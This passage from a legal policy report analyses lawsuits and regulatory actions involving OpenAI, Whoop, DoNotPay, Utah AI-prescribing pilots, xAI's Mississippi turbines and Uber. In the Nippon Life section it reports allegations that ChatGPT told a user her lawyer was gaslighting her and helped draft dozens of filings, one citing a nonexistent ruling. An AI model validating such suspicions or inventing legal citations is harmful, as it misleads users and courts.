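The statute fits the part of this case that concerns OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT's safety well. Those statements are the company's own, so Section 230 is unlikely to protect them, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Florida also would not need to establish that ChatGPT is a product. But a law on business practices may not cover everything a chatbot writes in a private conversation, and OpenAI could still raise the speech defence against claims about that output.

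On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. While the case continues, the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, bar minors from ChatGPT and limit its human-like features, according to *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026). Florida is suing under a general law on trade practices, but the restriction on new models would amount to prior approval. A court could correct misleading claims about safety with a much narrower order.

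OpenAI had launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, which may help it argue that a ban on minors is unnecessary. By early December, there was no sign that the court had ruled on the injunction or on whether the statute covers the conduct Florida alleges. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert expects the suit to offer other plaintiffs a "playbook" whether or not Florida wins.

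Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23. The most detailed account available is *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), but ChatGPT wrote it, so it is a poor basis for judging the strength of the case. According to that account, Texas is suing under its deceptive trade practices law and the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act. It wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, and independent approval of new models before Texans can use them.

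The SCOPE Act raises much the same problem as the British law. Most of its duties apply to services where users can interact socially, create profiles and post content that other users can see. An ordinary private conversation with ChatGPT does not obviously fit that description. Texas could point to features that let users share conversations or work together, but it would have to show that those features meet the Act's definition. The state's deceptive trade practices claim does not depend on them, so it could survive even if the court decides the SCOPE Act does not cover ChatGPT. No court appeared to have ruled on either claim by early December 2026.

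## Chatbots that give medical or legal advice

Product liability suits follow an injury. In one, reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Older laws apply before any injury. The FDA must authorise many medical devices before sale, and states require a licence to practise medicine or law. Developers whose chatbots discuss rashes or draft court motions usually argue that the product is a general-purpose tool, that it only provides information, and that users have agreed not to treat its answers as professional advice.

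### Medical devices and intended use

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing a disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Whether a camera app is a device could therefore depend on whether its maker sells it for counting freckles or for spotting melanoma.

The maker's own account of its intentions is not conclusive. In its *Warning Letter* (2025) to Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, the FDA explained that it looks for "objective intent", which a company can reveal through its statements, the product's design or the circumstances in which it distributes the product.

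Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that wellness software is excluded if its maker intends it solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. Congress also excluded some software that advises clinicians, but only if it does not analyse medical images or signals and clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations instead of mainly relying on them. This exclusion does not cover chatbots that answer patients directly.

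The FDA also has a policy of leaving some low-risk wellness products alone even if they might be devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes this enforcement discretion from the statutory exclusion. The FDA can withdraw its policy, but it can't regulate excluded software as a device unless Congress changes the law.

### Practising without a licence

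State licensing laws apply based on what someone does. The Illinois Attorney Act bars anyone from practising law without a licence from the state's supreme court. In its complaint against OpenAI, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) notes that in 1933 the court defined the practice of law to include preparing court papers, drafting legal documents of all kinds and giving clients legal advice. Medical licensing works similarly. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes making clinical judgments and prescribing as work for licensed professionals.

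The rules on who may practice law began partly as protection for clients. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court wanted to protect litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Lawyers gained a commercial interest in the rules later in the century, when corporations began doing legal work. In 1917, Illinois separately banned corporations from providing legal services. People may still represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend may not do the legal work for them.

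If the activity determines whether the rule applies, a disclaimer should make little difference. Someone who drafts a neighbour's will does not escape the rule by saying she isn't a lawyer. Texas, however, exempts software that clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In 1999 a federal judge there held that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for filling in legal forms, was practising law without a licence, despite the program's disclaimer. Within months the legislature passed the exemption, and an appeals court vacated the ruling. The provisions that Nippon quotes from Illinois's general ban contain no such exemption.

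### Whoop's blood pressure readings

By May 2025 Whoop was offering Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates a wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. The wearer first calibrates it with an ordinary cuff. Whoop trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

FDA officials met the company twice that month and told it the feature was a medical device. Whoop disagreed in those meetings and in a June 2 letter, arguing that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis and that the wellness exclusion applied in any case. The FDA sent its warning on July 14, threatening seizure, an injunction and fines.

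The agency's main argument was that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker calls it. It had already cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels never mentioned diagnosis. Whoop's design also suggested a diagnostic purpose, because the app showed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. The company had also advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights."

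The FDA found that Whoop's disclaimers were not enough to outweigh the feature's design. It cited some people's use of the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers did not work. The agency's case did not depend on this evidence, so it would presumably have reached the same conclusion about a new product with no users.

The FDA's "inherently associated" test is broad. Doctors also use heart rate and breathing rate in diagnosis, and Whoop pointed out that wearable devices commonly report these measurements without FDA clearance. The agency's argument about risk was a better reason to single out blood pressure. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so a falsely low reading could persuade someone to go without treatment and possibly have a stroke. But the degree of risk mainly bears on whether the FDA should use its discretion, and does not explain why one measurement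 meets the statutory definition and another does not.

Whoop told the FDA that it would keep selling the feature, and it did. Its chief executive, Will Ahmed, later wrote that many experts had advised the company that its only option was to remove the feature.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its wellness guidance to extend enforcement discretion to noninvasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, provided that the readings are only for wellness, pose no safety risk and do not replace an authorised device, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). Such products may show values and trends and relate them to sleep or stress. The discretion does not cover them if the maker intends them for screening, diagnosing or monitoring a disease, according to RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*. Six months earlier,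 the agency had told Whoop that estimating blood pressure was not a low-risk function.

Whoop modified the feature and its labelling, and the FDA closed the case on June 17, 2026. In *Closeout Letter*, Krueger (2026) wrote for the agency that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements for the modified product. She did not concede that Whoop had been right about the law. Under the guidance, the FDA does not examine whether such products are devices, so the original dispute remains unresolved. Whoop kept the feature available throughout the eleven months between the two letters.

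The new policy also leaves a practical problem, because Whoop can control what it advertises and how it presents a blood pressure reading, but it cannot make users treat the reading as a wellness statistic. One user who sees 150 over 95 may be curious about her sleep, while another may be deciding whether to take her pills.

### General-purpose chatbots and the FDA

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has a stronger argument than Whoop had that its product is not intended for diagnosis. Whoop's feature produced only blood pressure estimates, whereas people also use ChatGPT to write code and plan holidays. Diagnosis is not the purpose of the whole product even if the developer knows that many users ask about symptoms. The argument would be weaker if the developer advertised the chatbot's diagnostic skill or built a separate mode for interpreting test results. The FDA could then use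 the company's statements and the product's design as evidence of intended use, as it did against Whoop.

The FDA has shown little interest in testing the point. It released the wellness guidance alongside revised guidance on decision-support software. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported that FDA commissioner Marty Makary told Fox News that if something is "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google", then "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added that the agency still had to guard against major safety concerns.

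An interview does not bind the FDA, and a later commissioner could take another view. But it makes enforcement less likely for now, and a developer could cite it in a fair-notice defence if the agency later sought penalties for past conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service, the wellness guidance does not specifically address AI products, and developers do not always know when the device rules apply to them.

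### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold an online subscription service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It claimed the service could draft "ironclad" demand letters, prepare complaints for small claims court and challenge speeding tickets, according to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

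ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC finalised the order in early 2025. It required the company to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The company also may not claim that its service can replace a professional unless it has evidence.

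The FTC accused DoNotPay of deception, so it did not have to decide whether the company was practising law. The case depended on the company's claims about its program, and the agency would have had much less to object to if DoNotPay had described the same untested program modestly. The order lets DoNotPay continue generating legal documents if it describes them accurately, but does not require it to improve them.

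### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon Life in January 2024 and agreed not to pursue it further. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she could not. According to the insurer's complaint, filed on March 4, 2026, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen the case.

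The judge denied the motion on February 13, 2025. By then Dela Torre had begun a second lawsuit, to which she later added Nippon. Nippon counts 44 motions and similar filings and 14 requests for the court to take notice of facts in that case alone. It says ChatGPT helped write all of them and one cited a ruling that does not exist. Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

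RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that "ChatGPT is not a person" and does not use any legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice.

The argument that ChatGPT is not a person addresses only part of the claim. Nippon sued OpenAI, and it answered this argument by saying that the company is responsible for its tool. The judge in the Workday case similarly saw no difference between delegating a hiring task to software and delegating it to people. The law that most obviously fits OpenAI is the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law, but Kalish notes that Nippon left it out of the complaint. Nippon relied instead on the older statute about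 unlicensed persons.

Kalish also accuses OpenAI of taking incompatible positions by praising ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice" while describing it as a system that predicts words. Both can be true, since a tool can be helpful without understanding the law, as a book of legal forms is. The better objection to OpenAI's comparison with a tool is that, on Nippon's account, ChatGPT responded to one woman's correspondence and wrote arguments for her case, which is much closer to what an unlicensed friend would do than to anything a book can do.

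OpenAI's terms of use are a weak defence against Nippon, which never agreed to them. Nippon says that OpenAI did not prohibit the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until October 29, 2025, after most of the events in the case. Even an earlier prohibition would not show that ChatGPT had stopped giving such advice.

OpenAI has a stronger point about who the licensing law protects. The Illinois court wrote in 1841 about protecting litigants from incompetent representatives, but the plaintiff here is the litigant's opponent. Dela Torre has described ChatGPT as a tool designed for people without lawyers. A court can also punish her directly for meritless filings. If a court treated every chatbot that drafts a motion as an unlicensed lawyer, many people who cannot afford a lawyer would lose help they now use. Two studies that Kalish cites detected AI-written text in more than 18 percent of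 filings by people representing themselves.

The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. OpenAI could win because Nippon chose the wrong statute, or because the judge decides an opponent has no right to sue under it. Neither ruling would establish that a chatbot can lawfully give legal advice.

### Chatbots presented as licensed clinicians

A state has an easier case when a chatbot claims to be a doctor or therapist, because the state can act against the claim without deciding whether software can practise medicine. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general's office announced an investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI over chatbots marketed as mental health tools. The office said such chatbots could impersonate licensed professionals and invent qualifications. The announcement did not establish that either company had broken the law.

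Since January 1, 2026, California has barred developers from using wording in an AI product or its advertising to imply that a licensed person is providing health advice, and the state's licensing boards can enforce the rule. New York legislators were considering a bill in March 2026 that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to disclose that they are AI.

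Rules against chatbots falsely claiming to hold a licence are fairly easy to apply because officials can read what the chatbot wrote. They do not cover a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose while correctly identifying itself as software. In that case, a state would have to rely on its general licensing or consumer protection law.

### Asking first in Utah

Nolla Health asked Utah for permission before its AI began prescribing. As with the exemptions for cars without steering wheels, the company accepted that existing rules would otherwise prevent its plan. It signed a twelve-month agreement with the state's AI policy office and professional licensing division, and launched on October 5, 2026. Patients pay a $4.99 subscription and upload photos of their faces. The AI assesses their acne and can prescribe a treatment without a doctor's visit, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial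 intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

The AI may choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments for the skin, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* excludes pills, hormonal treatments and all controlled substances. The system must also refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Physicians check less of its work as the pilot proceeds:

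| Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| About the next 500 | Physicians review prescriptions after the AI has issued them |
| Later patients | Physicians check a sample |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the final sample as weekly, but the policy office calls for monthly audits of at least 10 percent of prescriptions. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and must have refused every case it should have refused. Nolla does not advance automatically when it reaches a set number of patients.

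Nolla tested the system on over 10,000 cases before getting permission. As conditions of that permission, it has to pay for physicians and either buy malpractice insurance or insure itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from selling users' data and from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. General chatbot developers, by contrast, rely on disclaimers to stay outside professional rules. The state can end the pilot at any time.

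In return, Utah gets data that an ordinary chatbot launch would not produce. Companies in these pilots report monthly, and Nolla must also file quarterly figures on how often physicians agreed with the AI, how often it referred patients to a person, and what users complained about. Nolla must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and such an event returns every prescription to physician review. Outside auditors examine decision records with patients' identities removed.

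Even so, the early stages are too small to detect rare errors. If physicians found no serious mistake among the first 600 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit. An error that affected one patient in a thousand would have about a 55 percent chance of not appearing in that group. Later sampling could miss it too, although reports from patients may help to catch it.

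An earlier pilot has let Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026, for $4 each. In an April 20 letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) confirms that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Hooper Lundy adds that the incidents reported in the pilot's data were rated as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. That rating is reassuring about the incidents physicians found, but it does not rule out harms that nobody reported.

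Utah has since made it harder for Doctronic's AI to work without prior review. The company originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could advance, but now needs 250 within each group of medicines. The state also removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from the list. It could make these changes because Doctronic operates under an agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can revise or end.

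Utah's permission covers only state rules, and a licensed physician's name still appears on every prescription. The FDA keeps its authority over medical devices. Nolla's software analyses photographs to diagnose a skin condition, so it probably would not qualify for the federal exclusion for decision-support software even if only doctors used it.

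## Temporary power plants at AI data centres

In July 2025 xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to install gas turbines in Southaven to power a data centre. It said the turbines needed no air permit because they were mobile and temporary. The regulator agreed within four days, but a civil rights group whose members live nearby later sued. The dispute concerns the infrastructure behind a chatbot rather than the behaviour of a model, and the same permit rules would apply if the turbines powered a steel mill.

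### Air permits and movable engines

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA limits the concentration of certain pollutants in the air, and each state writes a plan to stay within the limits. A plan has the force of federal law once the EPA approves it. Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone builds a new "stationary source", meaning a building, structure, facility or installation that may emit a regulated pollutant.

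Major sources need a further permit. A plant like xAI's is a major source if it has the potential to emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant in a year. The applicant must model the plant's effect on local air, the public can comment, and the regulator sets emission limits based on the best available control technology. For gas turbines this generally means selective catalytic reduction, which is often designed to remove more than 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form smog.

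Mobile sources do not need these permits. Besides cars and trucks, they include "nonroad engines", such as a portable generator on a building site. Under federal regulations, a portable engine stops being a nonroad engine if it stays in one place for more than 12 months, and a replacement doing the same job counts towards the same 12 months. Even if it will leave within a year, an engine is not a nonroad engine if it is subject to the EPA's emission standards for new stationary sources.

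### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI first ran turbines without permits in Memphis, Tennessee, for its Colossus 1 data centre near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits there, took the view that portable turbines did not need one if they stayed for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal advocacy group, says xAI installed at least 35 turbines at the Colossus site, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The department later issued a permit for 15, which required catalytic reduction.

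Southaven is just across the state line, and the turbines there supply Colossus 2, which runs Grok. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought the site in July 2025. The civil rights organisation NAACP describes what followed in its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On July 29 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality sent xAI a two-paragraph letter exempting the turbines. The department called them mobile because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and temporary because xAI intended each to remain for less than twelve months. The first three arrived on August 1.

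The table combines figures from the NAACP's court filings with a June count from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Potential nitrogen oxides (tons a year) |
|---|---:|---:|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | — |
| November 2025 | 18 | — |
| December 2025 | 27 | 1,733 |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | 2,508 |
| June 2026 | 57 | — |

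The 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts, enough for about 400,000 homes. By late October 2026 the alleged emissions had reached more than 5,000 tons a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. (SpaceX, another Musk company, had acquired xAI early in the year.)

The NAACP's figures are its engineer's estimates of what the turbines could emit. The brief compares the turbines' potential 1,733 tons with the 743 tons that the area's next largest industrial source actually emitted, which exaggerates the gap. But the legal threshold for a major source is also based on potential emissions, and the estimate for the 27 turbines is almost seven times that threshold. xAI fitted catalytic reduction to the 14 smallest turbines. The larger ones rely on water injection, which the NAACP considers inadequate.

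Six schools are within two miles of the plant, according to *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP together with SELC. In the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), a nurse who lives less than a mile away reports wearing earplugs to sleep through the noise. A couple who live a few miles further away have discussed leaving a house that has been in their family for more than 20 years. These accounts mostly describe noise, worry and time spent indoors, which are easier to document than an increased risk of disease. The area already had poor air, and the American Lung Association gave both counties an "F" for ozone in 2026.

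### Whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile

Mississippi exempts "mobile sources" from its permit requirements without defining the term. In its June 2026 motion, the company argued that the turbines fell within this exemption, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). The turbines are on trailers, which can be moved, and the state's permitting agency had agreed in writing before the first one arrived. Uber had no such support in San Francisco, where the regulator told it to stop on the first day of its deployment.

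The NAACP relies on the EPA's definition, under which a mobile source is a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines do not propel themselves or carry anything, so they could only be nonroad engines. But an engine subject to the EPA's emission standards for stationary turbines cannot be a nonroad engine. Those standards apply above a certain size, which every turbine at Southaven exceeds.

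xAI could object that this reasoning is circular, because the standards apply only to stationary turbines and so cannot prove that a turbine is stationary. The standards' own definition answers the objection. A turbine is stationary if it neither propels itself nor is meant to move while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". xAI's turbines generate electricity while parked, so the trailers do not help.

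The turbines are also unlike a builder's generator. Many of them weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are about as long as two semi-trailers end to end, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. They stand on concrete pads, and xAI has connected them to gas, water and power lines.

The argument that the turbines are exempt because they are temporary is even weaker. Mississippi's rules list fifteen exclusions from the permit requirement, such as recreational heaters and equipment for preparing food in shops, but none for temporary installations. The rules also let the state issue a permit valid in several places to facilities that stay at a site only temporarily. That provision would have little purpose if a short stay were enough for an exemption. The 12-month limit does not create an exemption either, because it only removes nonroad status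 from engines that exceed it.

Mississippi's letter also relied on what xAI intended. The NAACP objects that a company could keep replacing its turbines and never need a permit, or change its plans after it had begun polluting.

### The EPA's rule of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, the EPA finalised new emission standards for stationary turbines, which took effect on January 15. The EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) includes a category for temporary turbines and limits their use to 24 months. Operators may not extend this period by swapping one turbine for another. A temporary turbine burning natural gas may emit no more than 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides, and its operator can show compliance with a manufacturer's certificate.

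Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* explains that a turbine loses its temporary status for the whole period if it stays longer than 24 months, so the operator could be liable for breaking the ordinary standards from the first day. Trinity handled xAI's correspondence with Mississippi about the Southaven turbines.

The EPA therefore treated a temporary turbine as a type of stationary turbine. Its explanation of the rule, quoted in the NAACP's brief, says that the agency had historically not regulated turbines as nonroad engines, "even those that may be portable". Some companies had wanted it to start doing so. The EPA did exempt portable turbines that it regulates under the mobile-source part of the Clean Air Act, but there may be none yet, because it has not historically regulated turbines that way. The exemption could become important if the agency later writes nonroad standards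 for turbines.

The EPA classified temporary turbines as stationary even while it was loosening its standards, which makes xAI's reading harder to defend. Sabin Center's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* notes that the final rule requires catalytic reduction only for large new turbines that run much of the time, whereas the Biden administration had recommended it for all stationary turbines.

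According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the EPA ruled that turbines like xAI's need permits. This slightly overstates the rule, which sets emission standards. The duty to get a permit before building comes from Mississippi's plan and other parts of the Act, although the EPA's classification undermines xAI's reason for claiming an exemption.

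Drone footage credited to Floodlight and published by Earthjustice shows unpermitted turbines still running nearly two weeks after the EPA's rule. On February 13, the NAACP formally notified xAI that it intended to sue. xAI added six more turbines between March 3 and April 14.

### The lawsuit and the federal government

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, usually after 60 days' notice, so a dispute about coverage can continue even if a state regulator agrees with the company. The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction to shut the turbines down until the companies had permits and pollution controls.

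On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the executive branch controls enforcement of the Act. A Pentagon official, Cameron Stanley, said in a supporting declaration that Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the campaign against Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state. Stanley's and Reeves's points are reasons to let the plant run, but they have no bearing on whether a turbine on a trailer is a mobile source. If the court had dismissed the case at the department's request, xAI would not have needed to win on that question.

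Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but could not end it over the plaintiffs' objection (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it does have the power to end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

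On October 30 Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but the court did not have to follow that position. Brown also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional.

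The ruling rejects xAI's main reason for not having permits, but it does not establish that xAI broke the law. Because Brown treated the permit question as one of law, xAI may have to win on appeal before it can use that argument again.

Mississippi's letter could still reduce any penalty, since a judge has to consider the company's good faith. General Electric escaped a fine because the EPA had given it no warning, and xAI can argue that it has a better case than General Electric because a regulator had expressly told it that it was exempt. That argument is much stronger for the turbines xAI ran in the autumn of 2025 than for those it added after the EPA's rule and the NAACP's notice.

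By early December 2026 the court did not appear to have ruled on the injunction. xAI and SpaceX also faced a proposed class action over the plant's noise. They had asked the court to throw out several of the suit's claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

### What xAI gained and what it cost

MZX Tech applied on August 22, 2025, for a permit for a different set of turbines at Southaven, with better pollution controls, and received it on March 11, 2026. If xAI had waited for that permit before building anything, it would have started about seven months later than it did. The first 18 turbines took roughly three months to install and start up, so at the same pace a permitted plant might have begun supplying the data centre in June 2026 instead of November 2025.

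On this estimate, xAI gained about seven months of computing, powered at first by turbines with a combined output of about 400 megawatts. The gain could be smaller, because xAI might otherwise have applied earlier or found other electricity. It also revised its application in January, which may have lengthened the wait. But the turbines mattered to the business, since xAI told the court that a sudden loss of power would largely stop Grok from working.

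Waiting for the permitted turbines would have meant much cleaner air for the neighbours. MZX Tech expects them to emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, less than a quarter of what the 27 unpermitted turbines could emit.

The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. For one violation lasting from August 1, 2025, to December 1, 2026, that comes to about $61 million, or 0.3 percent of the investment that Reeves cited. The total would be much larger if the court counted each turbine separately. In the decision model, each extra month adds less than $4 million per violation to the penalty F. A month of computing on this scale is probably worth far more than that to xAI.

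By early December, xAI had incurred legal bills in the NAACP's case, but the court had not penalised it. The NAACP had been seeking an injunction for seven months. An injunction would threaten xAI far more than a fine because it could cut off the data centre's power.

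## Which enforcement responses changed what companies did

In most of the disputes, companies stopped quickly only when an official decision took effect before any appeal. Uber withdrew its self-driving cars from San Francisco within a week of launching them. By early December 2026, sixteen months after the first turbines arrived in Southaven, no court had ordered xAI to switch them off. Fines had much less effect, though regulators rarely imposed one that was both large and collectable.

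### The cases compared

Time to compliance runs from public launch unless the table gives another starting point. Uber's London licence and the Cruise suspension come last because neither company denied that the rules applied to it.

| Case | Main tool | Time to compliance | Did the service stop? | Later permission | Same conduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving cars, San Francisco | Revoked registrations | 7 days | Yes | Test permit within three months | Moved the cars to Arizona |
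| Uber's limousine app, California | Notice, then a $20,000 fine | About 27 months, from notice to settlement | No | Permit for a subsidiary in 2014 | Used unlicensed drivers in Barcelona |
| UberPop, France | Fines, a ban and arrests | About 17 months | Yes | None for UberPop | Ran in other European countries |
| Zoox | Federal investigation | About 3 years, from certification to exemption | No | Exemptions in 2025 and 2026 | None known |
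| Tesla's Cybercab | Federal investigation | Open | No | No federal exemption | None known |
| Clearview, Europe | Fines and orders | Open | No | None | Ignored orders in several countries |
| OpenAI, Italy | Order to stop handling data | About 4 months | Yes, for four weeks | Returned after changes | Offered some changes across Europe |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Order to stop handling data | Open | Partly | None | Did not meet Berlin's requests |
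| DeepSeek, South Korea | Suspended downloads | About 1 month | New downloads only | Returned after changes | As above |
| Whoop's blood pressure feature | Warning letter | About 13 months | No | FDA chose not to enforce | None known |
| xAI's turbines, Southaven | Lawsuit by a civil rights group | Open | No | Permit for different turbines | Had done the same in Memphis |
| Uber's London licence | Two refusals to renew | 9 and 10 months, from refusal to new licence | No | A series of short licences | Not compared |
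| Cruise, California | Suspended permits | Same day | Yes, the driverless cars | Kept its permit to test with a driver | Not compared |

Thirteen episodes are too few for a statistical test, and four of them involve Uber. They also became public largely because a company resisted. When Uber refused to apply for a test permit in 2016, twenty other companies already had one, and their compliance attracted little attention. A company that cancels a launch after talking to its lawyers leaves no public record. The comparison cannot measure how many companies the rules deterred from launching, though it can suggest why companies gave way after they launched.

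To test whether fines deter ride-hailing companies, a researcher could list every city a company might have entered, including those it avoided, and record the possible penalties before looking at what the company did. Comparing similar cities with different penalties would then give some idea of the fines' effect. The explanations below lack such a comparison, so they rest on the order of events in each case and a few contrasts between cases.

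### Permits and the right to keep operating

California's DMV had much more power over Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, than it had over Uber in 2016, because Cruise held permits that the department could suspend. In early October 2023 a Cruise car was involved in a crash that injured a pedestrian. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the car had then made a "pullover" manoeuvre, which Cruise failed to disclose at a meeting on October 3. The department thought the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused such injury.

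On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise said it would stop all driverless operations in San Francisco, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The suspension had no end date, so Cruise had to satisfy the department before its driverless cars could return.

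Transport for London (TfL) also controlled a licence that Uber needed, but it could not stop the service while Uber appealed. TfL licenses private hire operators only if it is satisfied that each is a "fit and proper person". Uber's London subsidiary had held a five-year licence since 2012. On September 22, 2017, TfL refused to renew it, finding that Uber had misled the regulator about how the app handled bookings and had shown a lack of corporate responsibility on matters affecting public safety. TfL also cited Greyball, software that Uber companies had used elsewhere to avoid inspectors and police.

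When Transport for London (TfL) refused Uber a licence, Uber first suggested that TfL had "caved in" to special interest groups, according to *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), published by Brick Court Chambers, the chambers of TfL's barristers. By the time a magistrate heard the appeal in June 2018, Uber accepted that the refusal had been justified and argued that it had since reformed. She agreed, but gave it a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years.

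The licence had several extra conditions, which TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019) lists. Uber had to:

- provide an independently verified report on its compliance every six months
- add three non-executive directors to its board
- give at least 28 days' notice of changes to its operating model
- maintain arrangements for reporting possible crimes to the police

A taxi drivers' group challenged the magistrate's decision to license Uber, arguing that she had created a probationary licence that the law did not allow. Burnett and Supperstone (2019) rejected that argument in *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court*. A court could not license an unfit company for a trial period, but the magistrate had found Uber fit on the day of the hearing, so she could shorten the licence and add conditions.

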